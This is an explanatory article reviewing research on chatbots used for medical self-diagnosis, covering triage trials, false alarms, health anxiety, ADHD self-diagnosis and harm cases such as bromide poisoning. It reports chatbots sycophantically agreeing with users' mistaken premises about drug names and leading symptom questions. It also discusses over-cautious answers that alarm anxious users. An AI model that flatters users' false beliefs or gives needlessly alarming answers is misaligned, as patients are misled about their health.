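In the trial's best-known example, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache while at the cinema with friends. The intended answer is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, bleeding around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants given this case both used GPT-4o.

Two participants described similar symptoms to GPT-4o and got different advice. The first reported a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and over-the-counter painkillers. The second also reported a stiff neck and trouble with light, but described the headache as the worst ever, said it had come on suddenly and asked what to do. GPT-4o told this person to go to the emergency room because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

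Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to very similar messages. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told the newspaper. But only the second participant mentioned that the headache reached full force at once, which is the classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so a doctor who read the two messages would also have worried more about the second.

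The first reply is still a serious failure. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and pain from light should raise the possibility of meningitis however it began, and one question about how it began would have revealed the missing fact. The user could not have known that the word "suddenly" mattered.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the wording, because chatbots can give different replies to the same message and each participant saw only one reply. Separating the effect of the wording from chance would require sending both messages many times.

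### Picking the right suggestion

Even when the message is complete, the user still has to choose among the conditions the chatbot suggests. The chatbots mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions that users put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

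The conversations gave users little help with this choice, and some made it harder. In two of the 30 that the researchers read, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a side issue, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. In another, it told a participant in Britain to call part of an American phone number and also Australia's emergency line. Users can sometimes recover from such mistakes. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms in a kidney stone case, the participant redirected the conversation and reached the right answer.

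People without medical knowledge judge an answer by how it sounds. One participant explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". After the trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they had identified fewer of the conditions.

A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also suggests that fluent prose can make a weak answer as convincing to laypeople as a strong one. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and urgency, with ChatGPT ahead, while the laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. With only ten lay raters, mostly young and European, the result is tentative, but if it holds, better-written answers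 wouldn't solve the problem.

### Questions that contain their own answer

Several Oxford participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" A question like that may keep the chatbot from mentioning other possible causes. Stress can contribute to headaches, stomach trouble and a racing heart, so the accurate reply is often yes, and a worried person can easily take "yes, it could" to mean "yes, it is".

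Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with what the user says or seems to want, makes this worse. It probably arises because developers train chatbots on human ratings, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found the tendency in five commercial assistants across four kinds of task. The paper gives the example of someone who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic chatbot may accept that there is a threat and go through remote possibilities in a soothing tone, when the person needs to hear that the fear is unfounded.

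Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested how far this agreement goes. They sent five language models requests that treated the brand and generic names of 50 drugs as if they were different drugs. A patient might make the same mistake by asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain), so any answer that explains the difference is false.

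All five models could match brand and generic drug names almost perfectly when asked to. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 of the illogical requests, and the smaller Llama 3 model complied with 47. The larger Llama 3 model did best, but it refused only 21.

Changing the prompts showed that the models had the knowledge to do better. When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When they also prompted the models to recall the facts about the drugs first, each rejected 47 and explained that the two names meant the same drug. A patient who doesn't know that the request is mistaken has no reason to add either instruction.

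This is strong evidence that a chatbot can hold a fact and still contradict it to satisfy a request. It is weaker evidence about self-diagnosis, because the requests concerned drug names rather than symptoms and the experiment didn't measure how often a chatbot endorses a user's mistaken guess about an illness. The models also predate GPT-5. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which is more recent, found that a friend's remark playing down the symptoms could shift the advice in borderline cases. This suggests that the way people frame a problem still has too much influence on the advice from newer products.

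### A little information and too much confidence

A person who has read a chatbot's answer may also stop looking too early. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, studied this behavior in 86 American undergraduates, who did not use a chatbot. The students diagnosed each imaginary patient three times, with new symptoms each time. Each time, they chose one of four illnesses and then rated their confidence.

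One group had no medical information beyond the symptoms. A second group studied a sheet of illnesses and their symptoms for five minutes and then gave it back. The third group kept the sheet throughout. In a second experiment, the same students could choose after each diagnosis whether to see more symptoms. The overconfidence columns below show how far confidence exceeded accuracy, averaged over the three stages.

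| Group | Overconfidence, first experiment | Overconfidence, second experiment | Asked for more symptoms at the first opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet | 16 points | 19 points | 60% |
| Sheet for five minutes | 33 points | 31 points | 42% |
| Sheet throughout | 6 points | 12 points | 60% |

The students who had read the sheet briefly were the most overconfident and the least curious. Someone who reads about meningitis for five minutes and then decides their child has a cold may likewise be too sure of the answer to check for a rash.

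The overconfidence measure rises when people become more confident, but also when they become less accurate. In the first experiment, the five-minute group was nine percentage points less accurate than the group with no sheet, which accounts for more than half of the gap in overconfidence between them. In the second experiment, the groups were about equally accurate, so the gap in overconfidence reflects confidence more directly.

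Hong and colleagues treat the students who kept the sheet as having more knowledge, but these students may have done well simply because they could look things up while deciding. A chatbot user can also look things up, by going back to the conversation when a new symptom appears. If that explains the students' results, whether chatbot users resemble the second group or the third would depend on whether they go back.

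Participants in the Oxford trial also rated their confidence in the level of care they had chosen. GPT-4o and Llama 3 users were about as confident as the control group, and Command R+ users were less confident. The trial therefore found no sign that chatbots made people more overconfident about urgency than an ordinary search did. It didn't report the same comparison for the conditions participants named, where chatbot users were less accurate than the control group.

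### Would newer models change the result?

OpenAI responded to the Oxford trial that it had retired the model tested and that its current models are much better at health questions. According to The Star, it told The New York Times that these models are roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more questions addresses the right weakness, but the figure comes from the company's own data and doesn't measure whether the questions are useful.

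Better scores on medical tests would not be enough to show that the problem is solved. Bean and colleagues compared the models' scores on 236 exam questions with their users' results on the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by a language model. These identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did poorly on different cases. A developer who tested a chatbot only in these ways would have missed most of the failure.

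A larger trial could help answer this question. According to a copy of its registration on Syfrah (2025), researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan planned to enrol 6,360 people in mainland China and compare DeepSeek's models with search engines on 48 written cases. Participants guessed first without help, then answered again using their assigned tool, so the trial can measure whether a chatbot improves on a person's initial belief. The trial finished in July 2025, but the registration record, last updated that November, contains no results.

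The control condition has also changed. AI summaries were uncommon in search results when the Oxford team collected its data. If the team repeated the trial today, many people in the control group would read a language model's answer too.

### What happens with people who are actually ill

The other main limit of the Oxford trial is that nobody in it was sick. Participants were paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms, and some may have put in less effort than they would for real symptoms of their own. Someone who is ill can also answer questions that a written case doesn't cover. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they have no written description to copy from. It isn't obvious whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants did.

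Evidence from people's own questions is more encouraging about chatbots' answers. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?*, Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) ran a contest at an American university in which 34 people asked four chatbots 212 real or imagined health questions. Physicians judged about 76% of the answers accurate, close to the share of Oxford conversations that mentioned a relevant condition. However, the contest included a prize for the most harmful answers, so some entrants had a reason to provoke bad ones.

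The largest study with real symptoms is Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which 13,917 Fitbit users described their own symptoms to a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions to get more information, using either questions from a standard medical history or ones the model chose.

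Physicians then checked the chatbot's suggestions for 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from their own clinician. In this group, the four interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the user-led one. The reported diagnosis was among the top five suggestions in 77.5% of cases for the versions with standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that was not statistically significant. So ill people will supply the missing details if a chatbot asks, and it doesn't seem to matter much whether the questions follow a script.

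People also seem willing to put up with a chatbot's questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four smaller Google studies with 163 participants. People asking about their own health valued a chatbot that sought more context, even when they had to wait several turns for an answer. They rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, though laypeople's ratings are a poor guide to accuracy.

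Interviewing users addresses the first loss in the Oxford trial. It does less about the second, because SymptomAI's accuracy figures describe its list of suggestions, not what users believed after reading it. Users shown five possible conditions still have to choose among them, and the Oxford participants struggled to choose between about two.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 people who had urgent appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Before the appointment, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so that they could correct any mistakes, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and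 its top three suggestions included it in 75%.

These patients were in some respects easier to help than the general public. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and anyone without a computer or tablet. A physician watched every conversation and spoke to the patient straight afterwards to clear up any errors. In the version published in *The Lancet*, which covers 98 patients, physicians corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and because a doctor spoke to patients before they left the call, it can't show what they would have believed if they had decided for themselves after the chat.

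## Do these tools lead to overdiagnosis, needless tests and health anxiety?

People who say that chatbots cause overdiagnosis may mean false alarms, overly urgent advice, or overdiagnosis in the strict sense, which is diagnosing a real condition that would never have caused harm. The over-triage rates from vignette tests measure only overly urgent advice. They are little evidence of strict overdiagnosis, because a needless appointment can end with the doctor finding nothing. False alarms are harder to count outside a test, but simple arithmetic shows why they must be common.

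### Why most warnings about rare diseases are wrong

Suppose 10,000 people ask a tool about the same symptom, and 10 of them have a serious disease. The tool flags 90% of those with the disease and 5% of those without it.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Does not have it | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |
| Total | about 509 | about 9,491 | 10,000 |

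The tool flags about 509 people, and 9 of them have the disease. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, is just under 2%. For half of its warnings to be right, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in a thousand people without the disease.

Still, a person who gets the warning has about a 1 in 57 chance of having the disease, up from 1 in 1,000, and for some diseases that is high enough to make a test worthwhile. But someone who reads that a headache could be a brain tumour usually overlooks how unlikely it is.

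The share of warnings that are correct depends on how common the disease is among the people using the tool. If the same tool served a hospital clinic where 1,000 of 10,000 patients had the disease, it would flag 900 people correctly and 450 wrongly, so two-thirds of its warnings would be right. Test sets with a high share of emergencies therefore make a tool's warnings look more reliable than they would be when people use it at home.

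Most tools also consider many diseases at once. If a tool checked each user for ten serious diseases and wrongly flagged each one 5% of the time, about 40% of healthy users would get at least one false alarm. That figure assumes the ten errors are independent. In practice, the same vague symptom, such as tiredness, tends to trigger several warnings together, so fewer users would get any false alarms, but some of those who did would get three or four.

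Google's SymptomAI study counted the chatbot as right if the correct diagnosis was among its top five suggestions. Even when the chatbot is counted as right, at least four of those five are conditions that a person with one illness doesn't have. Adding a suggestion can only improve this kind of score, but it also gives the user one more disease to worry about. How much the user worries depends on whether the chatbot explains which suggestions are unlikely and whether the user believes it.

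### From a false alarm to an unneeded treatment

A false alarm can lead to overdiagnosis in the strict sense, but only through several steps. For example, someone with tension headaches reads in a chatbot's answer that the cause could be a tumour, worries, and asks a doctor for a brain scan. The scan shows no tumour but does show a small bulge in an artery. The patient now has a diagnosis, regular follow-up scans and perhaps an operation with its own risks. If the bulge would never have burst, the chatbot's mistake has led to overdiagnosis, even though the radiologist's report was correct.

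The steps from a tool's suggestion to overdiagnosis can stop at any point. The person may ignore the suggestion, the doctor may examine them and decide against a scan, or the scan may be clear.

The best evidence on whether looking up symptoms makes people more anxious and more inclined to see a doctor comes from the experiment in *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?* The researchers had 147 people, nearly all of them students, hyperventilate in a standardized test to bring on bodily symptoms, then randomly assigned them to google the causes, enter the symptoms in a medical app, or wait. Those who googled or used the app became more anxious about their health than those who waited, and felt a greater need to see a doctor. The app and the search engine had similar effects. Because the groups were assigned at random, looking up the symptoms probably caused the difference.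 But the symptoms were artificial and harmless, and the experiment measured the wish to see a doctor, not actual visits.

The only evidence on unnecessary visits is self-reported. AXA Health's *AXA research shows AI is driving people to delay care* presents a 2026 survey of 2,000 people, half of them AI users, that the British insurer commissioned. Of those who checked symptoms with AI, 59% said it had worried them into seeking help they later found they didn't need. Among people who didn't use AI, 27% reported seeking unnecessary care. The gap is large, but people with more symptoms or worries may have been more likely to choose to use AI. A visit that ends in reassurance can also seem unnecessary only in hindsight.

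The survey also found that 59% of AI users had delayed speaking to a professional because the tool reassured them, compared with 23% of non-users. Many people must have given both answers, so the survey can't show whether AI users see doctors more or less often overall.

Evidence from before chatbots is also limited. *Impacts of Symptom Checkers for Laypersons’ Self-diagnosis on Physicians in Primary Care* (Radionova, Ög and colleagues, 2023) covers 15 publications found in a literature search up to 2021, seven of them original research. Three suggested that symptom checkers might cause unnecessary contacts with doctors, but only one of those was a research study. Only one publication, a commentary, suggested that the checkers make people anxious. The reviewers concluded that the literature described expectations more than findings.

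None of these studies followed patients as far as a scan, an incidental finding or a treatment. In their 2026 review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues warn against treating evidence about one stage, such as what people believe, as evidence about the next, such as what they do. They found a marked shortage of evidence linking AI-generated misinformation to lasting changes in behaviour or clinical harm.

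Strict overdiagnosis is also hard to detect in a single patient. Once a surgeon has repaired the artery, nobody can know whether it would have burst. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing large groups over years and finding that one received more diagnoses and treatments but was no healthier. A case report of a chatbot user who had an unnecessary operation would therefore rest on a guess about what would have happened without the operation.

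Skin checks could plausibly lead to overdiagnosis, because a worrying photograph can quickly lead to a biopsy, which can find an abnormality that would never have spread. Tanatarova reports that Northwestern Medicine researchers tested ten apps that analyse photographs for skin cancer and found that none met benchmarks for identifying concerning lesions. This is a reason to distrust the apps, but it does not measure overdiagnosis, because such a failure could mean missed cancers as well as false alarms.

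### How many people come away more anxious?

In AXA Health's survey, 37% of AI users said they felt more anxious after checking their symptoms, although the same press release elsewhere gives the figure as 35%. In addition, 63% said AI had at least sometimes made minor symptoms sound more serious. The release doesn't give the share who felt calmer, so the 37% is hard to interpret.

*Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a systematic review, cites an older survey of 515 Microsoft employees in which 38.5% said that online health information had made them anxious and 50.3% said that looking up symptoms had made them less anxious. So a tool that makes nearly 40% of its users anxious may still calm more people than it makes anxious.

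Doctors tend to see the people whose symptom searches alarmed them. The same review describes a survey of 87 patients waiting to be seen at a gastroenterology clinic. Among those who had looked up their symptoms, 21% had become more anxious, 2% had become less anxious, and 77% reported no change. The reviewers point out that people whose searches calmed them may never have made an appointment. Clinicians likewise can't count the people a chatbot persuaded to stay at home.

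Rates of reported anxiety around online searching vary widely between surveys in emergency care. *eHealth literacy in emergency care*, a 2026 review, cites one study in which 39.9% of participants became anxious or worried while searching and another in which about 70% often or always felt anxious afterwards. Asking whether searching has ever caused worry will produce different answers from asking how often it does, and none of these surveys measured people's anxiety before they searched.

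*A randomized controlled trial of online symptom searching* (Martin, Quaye and colleagues, 2019) measured patients' anxiety before and after visits to two Baltimore emergency departments. It enrolled 300 patients with new symptoms that weren't urgent. While they waited, one group searched with Google's health features, which highlighted common diagnoses and information that physicians had checked. Another group used Google without those features, and the third didn't search. Patients rated their anxiety from 0 to 30, and the median change was zero in all three groups.

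Martin and colleagues call this reassuring. It counts against the idea that every search causes alarm, but it is weak evidence about people searching alone at home. These patients searched for about four minutes, and nearly half had already looked up their symptoms before arriving. They gave the second rating after seeing a clinician, who may have relieved any alarm the search caused. They also started out anxious, with median scores of 20 to 25, so their scores had limited room to rise.

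Anxiety fell significantly in the group with Google's health features and in the group that didn't search, but not in the group with ordinary Google. This may mean that better information helps, but the trial's table reports tests of the change within each group, which don't establish that the groups differed. Google employees co-wrote the paper.

The students and the emergency patients may have reacted differently because the patients were about to see a doctor, while the students had an unexplained sensation and a long list of possible causes.

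### Do anxious people use the tools more, or do the tools make people anxious?

Cyberchondria is health anxiety made worse by repeatedly searching online about symptoms. According to *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, a meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.63 between cyberchondria and health anxiety. The correlation is strong, but both concepts include distress about health, and it can't show which came first.

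Anxious people use these tools more. Wetzel, Klemmt and colleagues (2024), in *Only the anxious ones?*, surveyed 869 people in Germany between November 2020 and June 2021 and matched the 67 who had used a symptom checker with 67 non-users of similar age and education. On a 14-question scale of health anxiety, 52% of the users scored above the level that suggests a clinical problem, compared with 12% of the non-users. The sample was small, the team recruited some of the users through targeted advertisements, and the survey took place during the pandemic, so 52% is an unreliable estimate for users in general. The survey also measured anxiety and symptom checker use at the same time, so the checkers could have caused some of the anxiety.

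Studies that survey the same people repeatedly can better distinguish whether anxiety leads to searching or searching leads to anxiety. *The curious case of cyberchondria* (2016) followed 5,322 people aged 16 to 93 through four surveys. Those who were more anxious about their health searched more. Among people without clinical levels of anxiety at the start, the researchers found initial evidence that anxiety led to more searching and searching to more anxiety. They found no such cycle among people who began with clinical levels.

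For *Relationship Between Adolescent Health Anxiety and Health-Related Internet Use*, Svestkova, Smahel and Dedkova surveyed 2,500 Czech adolescents three times at six-month intervals from June 2021. Their model compared each adolescent with their own usual level, so that teenagers who are always anxious and always search a lot wouldn't be mistaken for evidence of an effect. Among those with medium anxiety at the start, an increase in health-related internet use predicted higher anxiety six months later in both intervals. Among those with low anxiety, it did so only in the first interval. Among the most anxious, neither internet use nor anxiety predicted the other.

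Searching had no lasting effect on the people it is supposed to hurt most, possibly because their anxiety and searching were already so high that neither could rise much. Searching could still keep the anxiety going, as *The curious case of cyberchondria* suggests, and a survey every few months would miss panic that lasts only an evening. *Position* (2025), a paper on over-cautious health answers from language models, cites a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt worse after checking symptoms online and people with low health anxiety felt relieved.

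Anxious people therefore search the web more, and searching somewhat raises anxiety in people who weren't very anxious before. Only about 1,100 of the Czech adolescents completed all three surveys. Neither study randomly assigned anyone to search, so something else, such as a relative's illness, could have affected both participants' searching and anxiety.

The evidence on chatbots mostly concerns who uses them. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a 2026 study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, found more chatbot use among those with anxiety disorders, after accounting for age and sex. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence didn't predict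 worse mental health. Neither study was specifically about checking physical symptoms. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* stated in October 2026 that direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria "is not yet established".

### Asking for reassurance again and again

Clinicians who treat anxiety have reason to worry that chatbots will encourage people to keep seeking reassurance. A person who fears that a twitching eyelid is the start of a nerve disease might ask a chatbot and feel better after a calm, plausible answer. They learn that asking brings relief, so they ask again when the doubt returns an hour later, and they never find out that the fear would have faded without an answer. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where people have intrusive fears and repeat actions to relieve them, therapists try to break this cycle, partly by asking the family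 to stop giving reassurance.

A chatbot will answer the same anxious question at any hour and as often as it is asked, whereas a spouse eventually gets tired of it. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* identifies chatbots' speed, patience and agreeableness as what makes them so suitable for the cycle of reassurance-seeking. In the opinion piece *Whatever Your Chatbot Is Saying, It Isn’t Therapy*, Saini and Bailen (2026), a psychiatrist and a psychologist at Massachusetts General Hospital, argue that this comforting of anxious users is much more common than the widely reported cases in which chatbots strengthened delusions.

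Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told Crisis Now that it had become more evident over the previous six to ten months that general-purpose chatbots may be reinforcing patients' anxious tendencies. In some cases, he said, they may be causing anxiety that wasn't there before. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Golden and Aboujaoude proposed that repeated chatbot conversations help people avoid uncertainty and so prevent them from learning to tolerate it.

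This account is psychologically plausible and fits what therapists know about reassurance from people. The direct evidence comes mostly from specialists' observations of their own patients, who sought help because they were already unwell. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s with generalized anxiety disorder and depression who came to depend on ChatGPT, but mainly for writing emails, interpreting social situations and making decisions. A case report can show that such dependence occurs, but not how often, or whether the patient's anxiety would have led to some other dependence without the chatbot.

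Records of ordinary conversations show that the repetition, at least, also happens outside clinics. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analysed HealthChat-11K, a large collection of real conversations about health, and found that users frequently got into loops of seeking information, especially about ambiguous problems such as mental health. In AXA Health's survey, 59% of AI users said that one question always or often led them to ask more, which the company calls the "AI Health Anxiety Loop". That figure doesn't show that anxiety drives the questions, since people also ask follow-up questions because the first answer was unclear or because they forgot to mention something.

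*Position* argues that overly cautious chatbot answers can fuel anxiety in people with OCD or health anxiety. It gives the example of a user worried about complications from a procedure, to whom both Google's AI Overview and Perplexity gave answers that could cause needless alarm. Comforting answers can also be a problem, because they can bring an anxious person back for more. It is unknown which effect matters more in practice, because *What's Up, Doc?* examined the users' side of the conversations and left the effect of different replies to future work.

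### Fears that the tools calm

Many people find a calm answer useful. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms. Those prone to health anxiety often said that chatbots worried them less than web searches, which had made minor symptoms seem catastrophic. "After asking AI, I felt calmer," one said. Another had persistent stomach pain and suspected a virus in the news. The chatbot suggested that recent meals were a more likely cause, and a doctor later agreed.

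By contrast, some interviewees who usually put off going to the doctor said they were more likely to go after a chatbot told them a problem needed attention. Ding and Wang see both effects as calibration, meaning that the person's concern moves closer to what the symptoms justify.

Whether it does move closer is uncertain, because nobody compared the interviewees' concern with their symptoms. Two-thirds of them were aged 18 to 25, and all had volunteered through social media. Ding and Wang then surveyed 546 AI users, who gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to statements that AI had helped them judge their symptoms sensibly, worry less about minor ones and recognise when they needed care. The survey covered current or recent users, so it may have missed people who stopped using a chatbot after it badly frightened them. Still, the comparison with web searches is plausible, because a chatbot can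 explain why a particular person's headache probably isn't a brain tumour, whereas a web page on brain tumours is written for everyone who might have one.

Participants in *Unveiling Usage Patterns and Explaining Usage of Symptom Checker Apps*, a 2024 study that followed users over time, reported feeling calm, relieved, distrustful or dissatisfied. One woke up with neck pain, learned from the app that it could be tension, and followed its advice to use heat and stretching, which helped. The same person found some of the app's questions alarming. A checker that asks about warning signs of serious illness will inevitably mention frightening symptoms to people who don't have them.

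Patients often see test results online before a doctor has explained them, which gives chatbots another opportunity to calm people. Scientific American's *A third of Americans say they’ve asked AI* notes that a chatbot's plain-language explanation could remove an unfounded fear or create one. Cait DesRoches, who directs OpenNotes, a nonprofit that promotes patients' access to their records, says in the article that nobody knows how well treating a chatbot as a health authority works for average patients.

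### Self-diagnosing ADHD and autism

It is harder to tell a false alarm from a useful suspicion in mental health. No scan or blood test settles whether someone has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or autism, and most people recognise some of the traits in themselves, such as losing their keys. A diagnosis of ADHD also requires that several symptoms began in childhood, that they cause problems in more than one part of life, and that another condition doesn't explain them better. A short online questionnaire usually covers little beyond the symptoms, so a person who can't concentrate because of depression or poor sleep can get a high score.

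If a user asks a leading question such as "I'm always distracted and never finish anything, so do I have ADHD?", a chatbot could help by asking about childhood or sleep, but it can also just agree. *What's Up, Doc?* found that people ask leading questions that can induce sycophancy. *Position* reports a related failure in which an AI tool answered questions about the symptoms of disputed conditions without mentioning that the conditions are controversial.

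Many people could receive such answers. In AXA Health's survey, 36% of AI users had checked symptoms related to mental health conditions in the past year. AXA's *2026 mind health report* (2026), a separate survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries, found that 61% said they used AI for mental health matters. Neither figure measures how many people concluded that they had ADHD, autism or another condition, or how many of them were right.

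Base rates can support a self-diagnosis of ADHD as well as undermine it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a questionnaire detects 90% of people with ADHD and wrongly flags 10% of those without it. If 1,000 adults take it because of a popular video, and 30 of them have ADHD, it will flag 27 people correctly and 97 wrongly, so about one in five positive results is right. If the 1,000 are adults who have struggled with work and organisation since school, and 200 have ADHD, it will flag 180 correctly and 80 wrongly, so more than two-thirds of positive results are right. The same score can therefore mean very different things for two people, depending on how common ADHD is among people with similar histories.

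The strongest argument for taking self-diagnosis seriously is that clinicians have overlooked many people who fit the second description. A quiet girl who daydreamed through lessons was less likely to attract attention than a boy who ran around the classroom, and an autistic adult who has learned to imitate other people's conversation may not seem autistic in a short appointment. Such a person may have spent years in treatment for anxiety before reading a description that fits. Adults often get an assessment only if they ask for one, so self-diagnosis can lead them to care they should have had earlier. Ding and Wang's interviews with people who had put off seeing a doctor make this effect plausible, though the interviews concerned health problems in general.

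Strict overdiagnosis is possible too. A clinician may confirm that someone just meets the criteria, though the person may have been managing well. If they then take a stimulant that does little for them, or start to avoid things they used to cope with, the correct diagnosis has left them worse off. For someone whose job or marriage is suffering, the same diagnosis could bring effective treatment. To find out which outcome is more common, researchers would have to follow people from first suspicion through full assessment, then check a year or more later whether their lives had improved.

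## What harm has followed when people treated themselves on a tool's advice?

A mistaken self-diagnosis can cause physical harm when someone acts on it alone, by taking a medicine, changing a dose or staying at home when they need treatment. Most of the evidence consists of individual cases: one in a medical journal, one in the press, eight reports to the French medicines agency and a few lawsuits. Few include a record of what the chatbot wrote.

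### Salt replaced with bromide

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe the best-documented case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man with no history of medical or psychiatric problems went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he reported taking no medicines or supplements.

His physical examination was normal, but his blood chloride measured 126 mmol/L, well above the normal maximum of 108, while his sodium was normal at 141. Doctors can check such results with the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate. It is normally positive because blood contains other negatively charged particles that the calculation leaves out. His bicarbonate was 36, so his gap was 141 − 126 − 36, or −21. A gap this far below zero suggests a false measurement. The hospital's chloride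 test also reacts to bromide, a chemically similar substance, and reads too high when the blood contains a lot of it.

After consulting poison specialists and ruling out other causes, the doctors concluded that he most likely had bromism, or chronic bromide poisoning. Many over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety once contained bromide, which may have contributed to up to 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early twentieth century. US regulators phased it out between 1975 and 1989.

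During his first day in hospital the man became more paranoid and began to hallucinate. He was very thirsty but suspicious of the water staff offered him. After he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic and intravenous fluids.

Once he had improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and found advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After reading on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 mg/L, more than 230 times the normal maximum of 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off the antipsychotic before he left and was still stable two weeks later.

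According to a commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025), the blood results pointed to bromism only once the doctors knew about the patient's exposure. In the case report, however, the doctors suspected bromism before they heard about the salt.

The evidence that bromide poisoned this man is about as good as a single case can provide. A dedicated test measured the bromide, his symptoms fitted, and he recovered after he stopped taking it. ChatGPT's part is much less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation and nobody can confirm what it told him. They think the passage he read was probably about another use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The man could have received a similar answer.

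He might also have tried something like this without a chatbot. He already distilled his own water, and his diet was so restrictive that he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. Other patients have developed bromism in recent years from taking dietary supplements, sedatives or too much of a cough medicine. The best reason to give ChatGPT some of the blame is Eichenberger and colleagues' point that a medical expert would almost certainly not mention sodium bromide to someone looking for a salt substitute.

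Asked about the case, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment in the company's terms, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. The company also said at the time that its safety teams were working to reduce risks and to train its products to encourage people to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. The man probably used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, so his experience is weak evidence about current models.

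### HIV drugs bought without a prescription

In January 2026 the press reported that a man in Delhi had bought HIV-prevention drugs without a prescription after consulting a chatbot, and then developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome. The syndrome is a rare and sometimes fatal reaction, usually to a medicine, in which the skin and the lining of the mouth and eyes blister and peel.

The drug can cause this reaction whoever recommends it, and a doctor would usually have had no way to predict it. But a chatbot can affect whether someone takes the drugs at all, which ones they choose and what they do when a rash appears.

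Each of these could have made a difference. A clinician would first ask how the person might have been exposed to HIV, because many people who fear infection have run almost no risk. The clinician would also test for HIV, check the kidneys and choose the drugs. The choice matters because nevirapine, an older HIV drug, is much more likely to cause this reaction than the drugs doctors now usually prescribe for prevention. A supervised patient should also know to get help immediately for a rash with fever or blisters.

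If the man had a real exposure and took standard drugs, the chatbot's suggestion may have been reasonable and the reaction bad luck. If he had no meaningful exposure, he took a serious risk for no benefit. Whoever sold him the drugs without a prescription also bypassed a safeguard. The case is weaker evidence than the bromide poisoning because a press story lacks the test results and timeline other doctors would need to check the cause.

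### The French medicines agency's eight reports

The French medicines agency, ANSM, warns in its alert *Médicaments et traitements* that an AI's advice about medicines can be dangerous. According to Chauvin (2026), in *Automédication par l'intelligence artificielle*, the agency issued the alert on 26 November 2026, after at least eight reports between 2024 and 2026 of medication errors or adverse effects linked to chatbots.

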